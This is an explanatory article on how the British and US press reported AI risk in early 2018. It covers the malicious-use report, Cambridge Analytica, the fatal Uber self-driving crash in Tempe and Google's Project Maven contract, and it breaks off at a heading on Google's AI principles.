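# Press coverage of AI risk in 2018

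## What did the press mean by AI risk as 2018 began?

Between January and July 2018 the press in Britain and the United States ran many stories about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), software that does things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face or steering a car. A group of researchers warned that criminals and hostile states would use the technology against the public. Reporters revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and AI researchers pledged not to help build autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, kept warning that AI might one day threaten humanity's survival.

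Journalists used "AI risk" and similar phrases for any harm that people blamed on AI, from biased software to human extinction. Readers who saw these phrases in a headline could not tell whether the danger was a car already on the road or a machine that nobody knew how to build.

### The terms

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. All the AI in use in 2018 was narrow, and newspapers had written about it for years without much alarm. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes, for example, a 2006 New York Times passage on a search engine called Accoona and a 2016 passage on the software in Google's self-driving car, which American regulators thought could legally count as the car's driver.

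Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking described something like it to the BBC in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

Near-term harms come from systems that exist or that people expect within a few years: crashes, surveillance, bias, misuse and job loss. A 2014 New York Times article, which Fast and Horvitz also quote, reported scientists' fears that AI would put people permanently out of work, "roboticize warfare" and make "Orwellian surveillance" easier. Such warfare involves lethal autonomous weapons, called killer robots in headlines, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

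A news peg is the event that gives an outlet a reason to run a story. The peg for Hawking's warning was modest, a BBC question about an upgrade to the software he used to speak.

A frame is the angle from which a story presents its subject, and it suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. When AI researchers published an open letter about safety in January 2015, the news agency AFP headed its report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), and BBC News headed its own *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. AFP's headline presents a technical problem for scientists to study, while the BBC's presents the research itself as the problem and experts as the people who have to hold it back.

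In a content analysis, researchers take a sample of articles, code each one by fixed rules and count the codes. Because coders can disagree, a careful team has two people code the same material separately and compares the results. Xian, Li and colleagues did this in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) when they sorted newspaper and wire stories by topic. Their coders scored 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

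### Thirty years of AI in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz used content analysis to find out how the mood of AI coverage had changed. They collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph for 15 cents a time. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list applied to it. The researchers then grouped the paragraphs back into articles and calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each hope or concern.

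AI coverage shrank after 1987, when the field entered a slump known as the AI winter, and reached its low point in 1995. It grew rapidly from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds increased after 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then faded, while fear for jobs rose sharply in the last years of the sample. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

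The tripling started from a low base. The workers found only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, even though the researchers counted a mention if just one of three workers marked it. They had tested that rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI. It caught every relevant paragraph, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were irrelevant. Requiring two votes removed these false positives but missed 41 per cent of the relevant paragraphs. The researchers applied the same rule to every year, so the upward trend is more reliable than the number of mentions.

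Fast and Horvitz's list of concerns is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know whether talk of superintelligence displaced other worries. The list included loss of control, job loss, military uses, machines without ethics, a harmful "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence), harmful mergers of humans and machines, and slow progress, but not surveillance, biased software or criminal misuse. They could therefore show that fear of losing control had grown, but not that it had displaced concern about those near-term harms.

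Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft who measured the coverage, had himself co-chaired a panel of AI scientists on the field's long-term future. The sharp rise in coverage came after a front-page story about the panel's meeting at Asilomar in California.

Later studies of other outlets loosely fit this picture. According to Xian and colleagues, Garvey and Maskal found that AI news from 1956 to 2018 was mostly positive, while Nguyen and Hekman found that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo grew more critical in tone over time. Both findings can be true if coverage was favourable enough at the start.

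### Warnings, letters and a film, 2014 to 2017

By the time the New York Times sample ended in May 2016, the press had spent two years reporting warnings about AI from famous people, most of whom did not work on it. An early one was a May 2014 op-ed in The Independent by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, pegged to the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. The headline named only Hawking. The four warned of autonomous weapons soon, economic upheaval after that, and, further off, machines that could improve their own design. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

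The website io9 reported this under the headline "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'", which changed the mistake from complacency to AI itself. The Daily Dot objected to the "virally eye-catching headline" and pointed out that the essay was about how hard it is to foresee the future of AI.

Musk's remarks lost their qualifications in much the same way. On 24 October 2014 an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked him about AI, and he said that if he were to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (2014) kept the qualification in its text but not in its headline. At the same event he compared building AI to summoning a demon. The Washington Post reported the line, Time wrote up the Post's report, and Fortune republished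 Time's version, Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk's practical request, for international regulation, came near the end. In an earlier tweet, quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had recommended a book on superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

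The January 2015 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology. About 70 researchers had met in Puerto Rico at the start of the month, with no reporters present, and the institute released the letter on 11 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI reliable and useful to society. Its signatories included Musk, Hawking, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. Its darkest passages were a reference to "potential pitfalls" and the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

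CNET's report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt said that was decades away.

Within days a columnist responded in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), concluding that journalists "are lying to you". He accused CNET and the BBC of interviewing nobody who had worked on the letter, and tech reporters of recycling old quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told him that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". Selman worried more about software that is faulty or goes too far, such as a mortgage lender's system that searches too deeply into an applicant's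 data.

The columnist was right about the BBC's headline. The signatories wanted more research and had not pledged to rein it in. The BBC's text was fairer, giving job losses and failures of AI-run infrastructure as examples, but it ended on Hawking's prediction about "the end of the human race", which came from his December interview and is not in the letter. The charge of lying went too far, because a research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence. After Musk gave $10 million for research grants that the institute would run, the columnist added a note admitting that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in superintelligence. The institute seems to have minded the coverage less than he did, since its own announcement, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists thirteen outlets as sample coverage, including CNET and the BBC.

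In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published that July, more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and feared people would use them for assassinations, ethnic killing and terrorism. They also feared for their field's reputation, and warned of a public backlash that could deprive society of AI's benefits. WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the January letter as "similar", also with Musk's and Hawking's support. The famous names were the same, but the January signatories had asked for research, not a treaty.

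In August 2017 the exaggeration began with the organisers of an open letter on autonomous weapons. Founders of robotics and AI companies addressed it to the United Nations body that negotiates limits on conventional weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asks governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and does not use the word "ban". But the University of New South Wales press release, which the institute reposted as *Killer robots* (2017), said that 116 founders from 26 countries wanted the UN to ban the weapons' use.

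In the Fortune article *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, Morris (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, but the headline did not reflect this. The World Economic Forum then republished the article as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). Musk did not lead the group; Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, was a key organiser, and Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics was the first to sign. But the press release listed Musk first among the signatories, and reporters followed it.

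Three months later the campaigners made their own fiction, a film of nearly eight minutes called "Slaughterbots", in which swarms of tiny drones recognise faces and kill people with explosive charges. Russell made it with a production company, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. He thought officials did not understand his warning that one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could buy. He told Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him "with a straight face" that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rebellious computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell presented the film in Geneva during the UN's November talks on the weapons, as Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

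*Slaughterbots* spread quickly, but the confusion persisted. Digital Trends quoted the chair of the talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, as saying that "the robots are not taking over the world", which the film had not suggested. Some reviewers compared the film to *The Terminator*. Its director, Stewart Sugg, quotes The Next Web on his promotional page as saying that it "makes The Terminator look like a Disney film".

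By late December, the film *Slaughterbots* had more than two million views and had prompted dozens of news stories. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gave those figures in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He thought the film was excellent propaganda but a poor argument. The film-makers replied point by point, and he answered them in February 2018 (CNAS 2018). He wrote that people who agree about what the technology can do may still disagree about how politics and institutions will respond to it.

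### The events of 2018

That exchange was barely over when the main stories of 2018 began.

| Date in 2018 | Event | Danger at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 February | Researchers publish a report on the malicious use of AI, and newspapers cover it | Deliberate misuse by criminals and states |
| 27 February | Musk attacks the psychologist Steven Pinker on Twitter | Superintelligence |
| 6 March | Gizmodo reveals Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify objects in drone video | Military use of narrow AI |
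| 11 March | Musk speaks at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Texas | Superintelligence |
| 17 March | The Observer and the New York Times publish the Cambridge Analytica revelations | Misuse of personal data, political manipulation |
| 18 March | A self-driving Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | Accident |
| 4 April | The New York Times reports a protest letter by Google staff against Maven | Military use of narrow AI |
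| 1 and 7 June | Google tells staff it will not renew the Maven contract, then publishes its AI principles | Military use of narrow AI |
| 18 July | Researchers and companies pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons |

Four of these events fell within 13 days, from 6 to 18 March, and each involved a different danger. Two of the nine entries are about superintelligence, and in both cases something Musk had said prompted the coverage.

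## How did the press report misuse, manipulation and a fatal crash?

The first big AI story of 2018 was about deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published on 20 February, described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack others. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. The institutions included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and CNAS, whose Paul Scharre had recently argued about *Slaughterbots*. The work began at a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017.

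### The malicious use report

Much of the argument was about the cost of labour. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or research a single victim and write something convincing, but doing that research and writing for a million people takes too much skilled work. Software that did both could let a fraudster send convincing emails on that scale. This example came from digital security, the first of three domains. In physical security, one person might launch many armed drones that steer themselves. In political security, a government might use software to search surveillance data for dissidents.

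Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody meant to harm somebody else's security. They therefore excluded accidents, biased software and mass unemployment. AI that matches or exceeds people at everything was also outside their main scope, and they discussed it only briefly at the end. They did not intend their scenarios as definitive forecasts, and they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

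They made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take misuse seriously when choosing what to work on, and warn the people concerned when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, which have dealt with these problems for longer. More kinds of people should join the discussion. They raised new laws only among the questions for further research.

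The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, used more dramatic language, including "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists", a "clear and present danger" and, in a quotation from Brundage, "superhuman hacking". A photograph at the top showed a Royal Air Force Reaper, a military drone that people fly by remote control. The release also went beyond the five-year limit. It referred to the next decade, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge authors, referred to "the next five to ten years". It did not mention Musk, Hawking or killer robots.

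The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* relied heavily on this release. The four recommendations and most of the quotations are nearly word for word the same. The BBC also interviewed Shahar Avin, the second author, who explained the five-year limit. It introduced his examples as ways in which AI "could turn 'rogue' in the near future", though in each example a person does the harm, such as a hacker who uses software to find weaknesses in code, or someone who buys a drone and trains it to recognise a particular face. The release had used "rogue" only to describe states. The picture at the top of the BBC's story, a pointing robot, also came from a photo agency rather than the release.

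The BBC made a similar slip when it wrote that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, trains AIs to "superhuman levels of intelligence". Brundage had been talking about superhuman performance at particular tasks, which narrow AI had already achieved at chess and Go. Readers who knew the word "superhuman" from stories about Musk could easily have thought the BBC meant superintelligence.

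AFP's story is harder to judge. Hood (2018), in *Top experts warn against 'malicious use' of AI*, quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh on the report's main subject, "ways in which people could do deliberate harm with AI". Hood then retold the report's most cinematic scenario, in which a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb enters the German finance ministry among other robots of the same make, sweeps the floors as they do, recognises the minister and explodes. Hood called this "plausible" at the start of the passage and a "sci-fi storyline" at the end. The scenario was already in the original, written as a mock police report, so AFP can hardly be faulted for using it.

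AFP also had some reason to bring up autonomous weapons. The press release had a sentence about them, and Brundage told Hood that he worried about terrorists using autonomous drones. AFP itself added Musk, Hawking and "killer robots", citing the 2017 letter to the UN. Hood wrongly listed Hawking as a signatory of that letter. Hawking had signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

The alarm, the longer time horizon and the exploding robot came from the authors or their university. Newsrooms added the humanoid robot, the rogue AI and the celebrities, although the group had asked in the same document for better stories about AI than the "robot apocalypse".

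Other outlets kept closer to the subject, though not always in their headlines. In Fortune, Vanian (2018) wrote in *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future* that the authors were not worried about robots taking over as in *Terminator*. Simonite's (2018) Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, called the list of misuses "sometimes lurid" and concentrated on researchers' responsibilities. SiliconANGLE's headline, *AI will go 'Black Mirror' if we're not careful* (2018), referred to a dystopian television series.

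Reuters, whose story the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2018) republished, kept the five-year limit. It also gave an example of how fast the subject was moving. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted fake video of politicians, and while it was still being written, people began posting "deepfakes", pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. But Reuters counted 25 authors instead of 26, and reported a recommendation to regulate AI "as a dual-use military/commercial technology", which is not among the paper's four recommendations. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018), which the German broadcaster compiled from agency copy, has both mistakes. Such errors could spread widely, since the Centre for the Governance of AI claims on its page for the paper that "hundreds of news providers" covered it.

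The forecasts have held up well for digital and political security. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using AI in cyber operations, and that people were misusing it for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. They had little systematic data on how common these harms were, and thought that manipulation, though documented, was not yet widespread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people using the company's Claude models for hacking, propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents, in cases it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the company's most notable cases, not a typical sample, and they date from about three years after the five-year window closed. There is less evidence on physical attacks. Bengio and colleagues have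 chapters on biological and chemical weapons but none on armed drones, partly because they cover only general-purpose AI.

### Cambridge Analytica

The February report's political scenarios included a campaign that sends personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Less than four weeks later, the press reported what seemed to be a real case.

The Observer and the New York Times published their reports on Cambridge Analytica on 17 March. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm, who gave the Observer a dossier of emails, invoices, contracts and bank transfers, according to the copy of the Observer's report posted on ZNetwork. *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook* (2018), the New York Times' guide to its coverage, also mentions a cache of internal documents. Facebook had announced the night before that it was suspending the firm. Morris (2018), in Fortune,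 thought Facebook had timed the announcement to get ahead of the newspapers.

Neither the Observer nor The New York Times opened its Cambridge Analytica report with AI. The Observer's *50 million Facebook profiles harvested for Cambridge Analytica in major data breach* (Cadwalladr and Graham-Harrison, 2018) described a "data analytics firm" with a "powerful software program" for predicting and influencing votes. The New York Times report, which appeared in Australia in The New Daily as *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), began with a "voter-profiling company" that had promised its backers tools for identifying voters' personalities but lacked the data to make them work. Wylie told the Observer that the firm had "built models" to target people's "inner demons".

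The press described the episode as a data breach, blaming Facebook and treating privacy law as the remedy. Facebook objected to the word "breach", arguing that nobody had broken into its systems and that users had agreed to share their information.

The same two reporters gave the software more attention in a companion piece, which ENS de Lyon's teaching site excerpts in *50 million Facebook Profiles Harvested for Cambridge Analytica in Major Data Breach* (2018). They called it an "algorithm" that sounded "almost too dystopian to be real", and wrote that a few dozen "likes" could give a strong prediction of how someone would vote.

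Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had about 270,000 people take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The quiz scored them on five traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. The app also collected their Facebook data and, as Facebook's rules then allowed, data about their friends, which brought the total to 50 million people. A computer could then find which pages extraverts, for example, tended to like, and use those patterns to estimate the scores of friends who had not taken the quiz. Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica harvested 50 million Facebook users' data for Trump campaign* reports that about 30 million profiles had enough information to match them with other records and build personality profiles. The campaign could then choose an advertisement for each type of person.

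Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel had shown in 2013 that "likes" could be used to predict personal traits. They recorded which pages each of about 58,000 volunteers had liked, reduced the thousands of pages to about a hundred underlying patterns, and used regression, a standard statistical technique, to predict each trait from those patterns. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time. It was much worse at predicting personality. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with people's quiz scores for openness to experience and about 0.3 for neuroticism, where 1 would be perfect. Even a correlation of 0.43 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation between people unexplained. Press claims about predicting people's party were therefore better supported than claims about identifying their psychological weaknesses.

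This was machine learning, so it was AI by a loose definition. But the scandal would have been much the same if the firm had not used any sophisticated analysis on the data.

Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, was similarly sceptical of the technology. In October 2020 she wrote to a parliamentary committee that the firm and its parent company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. She thought the firm had exaggerated how much data it held on American voters, and she found that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She also found no evidence that it had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party, although the Observer's first sentence had said it worked with "the winning Brexit campaign". Her findings did not excuse the way the firm got its data. But the newspapers had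 based much of their account of its power on a whistleblower and the firm's own sales pitch, and both the whistleblower and the firm had reasons to make it sound powerful.

AI became prominent in the story only in April, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented it to Congress as a solution. Testifying on 10 and 11 April, he repeatedly answered questions about terrorist propaganda, hate speech and fake accounts by saying that AI would find them. He said that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI already flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it. He said hate speech was harder to detect because it depends on context, and he expected useful tools in five to ten years. The Washington Post was sceptical, and its headline about his promises included the words "Just don't ask when or how."

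The Post might also have asked how this related to Cambridge Analytica. Software that recognises terrorist videos would not have stopped Kogan, whose app was able to collect data about its users' friends because Facebook allowed it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 pm on 18 March, a Volvo driving itself in an Uber test hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. This time the AI was central to the story, and the New York Times put it in the headline: "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona, Where Robots Roam". A week before the crash, Musk had forecast at SXSW that self-driving cars would soon be much safer than human drivers.

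Early press reports put the blame on Herzberg. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, who had seen the video from the car's camera, told the San Francisco Chronicle that any driver, human or computer, would have struggled to avoid Herzberg because she "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Other outlets repeated Moir's account. The police released the video on 21 March. The road looked very dark, which seemed to support Moir, but a second camera showed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down for much of the time before the impact. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

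Reporters then examined the car's technology. Lidar, the car's laser sensor, works in the dark, so the shadows could not explain why the car had failed to stop. The president of Velodyne, which made the lidar, told Bloomberg that the sensor should have detected Herzberg and that braking was up to Uber's software. On 23 March the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to travel 13 miles without a human having to intervene. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

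The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to reach its conclusions. Its final report, from November 2019, shows that the car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but its software failed to classify her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; the car was travelling at about 44 mph |
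| 5.2 | Other object | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternately | Expected her to stay still or to move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Saw her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised a likely collision but held back from braking |
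| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. It classified a woman with a bicycle in the middle of the road as a stationary object, then as a vehicle in the next lane, then as a stationary object again. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

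Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms kept making the cars brake for no reason. The pause was supposed to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements for the investigators, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

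Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show. The NTSB calculated that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked afterwards.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Arizona's loose supervision of the tests and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk also contributed. Coverage in the first week had identified most of these factors, but separately. Moir's account proved the least accurate, because the car detected Herzberg more than five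 seconds before the crash and an attentive operator would probably have avoided her.

More US drivers said they were afraid of riding in self-driving cars after the crash. In late 2017, 63 per cent told the American Automobile Association (AAA) that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In a survey published in May 2018, the figure was 73 per cent, and AAA linked the rise to recent accidents.

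The timing is consistent with the crash having caused the rise, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of other events that spring. On 23 March, five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in California and killed its driver. AAA also questioned different people each time and had no comparison group that had not heard the news. Its figure had already changed by more than this without a similar shock, falling from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent by the end of that year. It was still 71 per cent in 2019, so the rise did not fade quickly.

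Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible for the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

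## How did Project Maven and the weapons pledge bring military AI into the news?

On 6 March, twelve days before the crash in Tempe, the technology site Gizmodo broke the news that Google was working on the Pentagon's Project Maven (Conger and Cameron, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*). The Pentagon had set up the project in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. It also let the military track people's movements to and from different places. The Pentagon had reportedly been using it against Islamic State since December.

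Conger and Cameron relied on anonymous sources inside Google. Word of the project had spread on an internal mailing list the week before. Some employees were outraged that the company was helping with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised ethical questions that Google ought to discuss. In a statement that Gizmodo printed at length, a Google spokesperson said the company was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon refused to discuss its contractors.

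Google could describe what its software did, but it had little say over how an analyst used a flagged image. An image of a truck stopped outside a house could help someone warn a patrol or plan a strike. Evidence for the second use was already public. Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, repeated Google's "non-offensive" claim in Fortune that evening. He also quoted Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge of Maven, who had said in July 2017 that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Vanian did not point out that the two statements were hard to reconcile.

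### The staff revolt

Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, had drawn attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), published in the New York Times on 4 April, reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The signatories wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to pull out of Maven and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later reached about 4,000.

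The letter gave other outlets a reason to cover the story, which the New York Times framed as a "culture clash" between Silicon Valley and the federal government. Shane and Wakabayashi described the software carefully, writing that the Pentagon's programme used AI to interpret video and "could be used to improve the targeting of drone strikes". By 1 June the Associated Press (2018) had dropped the "could" and described Google's algorithms as a means to interpret video "and improve the targeting of drone strikes".

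The reported number of resignations also grew as the story was repeated. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees were leaving over Maven, some for ethical reasons and some because they thought management was not being open with them. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, repeated the figure correctly in Fortune. Less than four weeks later, another Fortune writer put it at "dozens of workers".

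Academics outside Google also wrote an open letter. One of them, Peter Asaro of the New School in New York, told the World Socialist Website (2018) that Maven's software would not need much adjustment to become a target recognition system on an armed drone, one that "could function without meaningful human control". Asaro was predicting what a later system might do, and the worry was reasonable. It quickly became the main point of an interview on the public radio programme On the Media, in which the Gizmodo reporter Kate Conger said that Maven labelled objects such as houses and cars. When the host, Bob Garfield, asked why Google's staff minded, she said they feared a chain of events in which "eventually a computer can decide whether or not to take a human life". Garfield compared this to *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, two 1964 films about accidental nuclear war. Conger agreed, and by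 the end of the interview they were discussing the rights of sentient machines.

### The case for the work

The Pentagon made a practical argument for the software, which Cukor hoped would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. Greg Allen, who had co-written a report on military AI and was a fellow at CNAS, Scharre's think tank, similarly said that analysts could not keep up with the video.

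Google's defenders also pointed out that anybody could download TensorFlow, so the Pentagon could have used it without asking. Conger rightly called this a red herring, because Google had accepted a contract worth millions of dollars and was supplying engineers to help the Pentagon, which is different from publishing code.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended the contract in Greene (2018), *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*. She described it as limited work on "low-res object identification" and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". She gave no evidence that it had saved any, though better identification might stop a drone crew from attacking the wrong people. It might equally help them attack more people. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Google's parent company and also chaired a Pentagon advisory board, had said the previous autumn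 that people in technology worried about the military using their work "to kill people incorrectly". Many of the protesters did not want to help the military kill anyone, so greater accuracy would not have satisfied them.

### "Red meat to the media"

On 30 May the New York Times published emails that Google staff had exchanged in September 2017, when the company won the contract and had to decide whether to announce it. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called weaponised AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field. "This is red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google," she wrote. She worried about reporters taking up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons", and she wanted to protect the "very positive images" of AI that she and Greene had been promoting.

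Li reportedly brought up Musk as well. Perisic's article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, *Leaked Google Emails Show Employees Worried What Elon Musk Would Think*, quotes her as writing, "You probably heard Elon Musk and his comment about AI causing WW3." Musk had tweeted that month that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Perisic turned Li's sentence into a headline about employees' fear of Musk's opinion, but in the passage he quotes, Li is afraid of reporters and cites Musk as an example of why they would be interested. Perisic also wrote that Google announced the contract in March 2018, but Gizmodo had revealed it and Google had confirmed it.

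The email shows Google employees considering press coverage six months before any reporter wrote about the company's part in Maven. Li, a senior scientist there, predicted how the press would frame the story, and her colleagues were weighing publicity as they decided what to say. They said nothing in public, and their secrecy became part of the story when it came out. Li's prediction was fairly accurate. A Fortune (2018) newsletter about the emails asked whether readers thinking about AI's future should picture Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator or the voice of the *Star Trek* computer.

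Two days after the emails appeared, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo's report of the meeting, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that Google would not choose to take on Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She said Google had made the decision to take it on when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put the end of the contract in March 2019, while the Associated Press put it at the end of 2019. Bloomberg's date fits better, since the deal began in September 2017 and the Associated Press itself said it ran for 18 months. The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google did not, and Greene wrote that "Google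 Cloud honors its contracts."

### What the AI principles allowed

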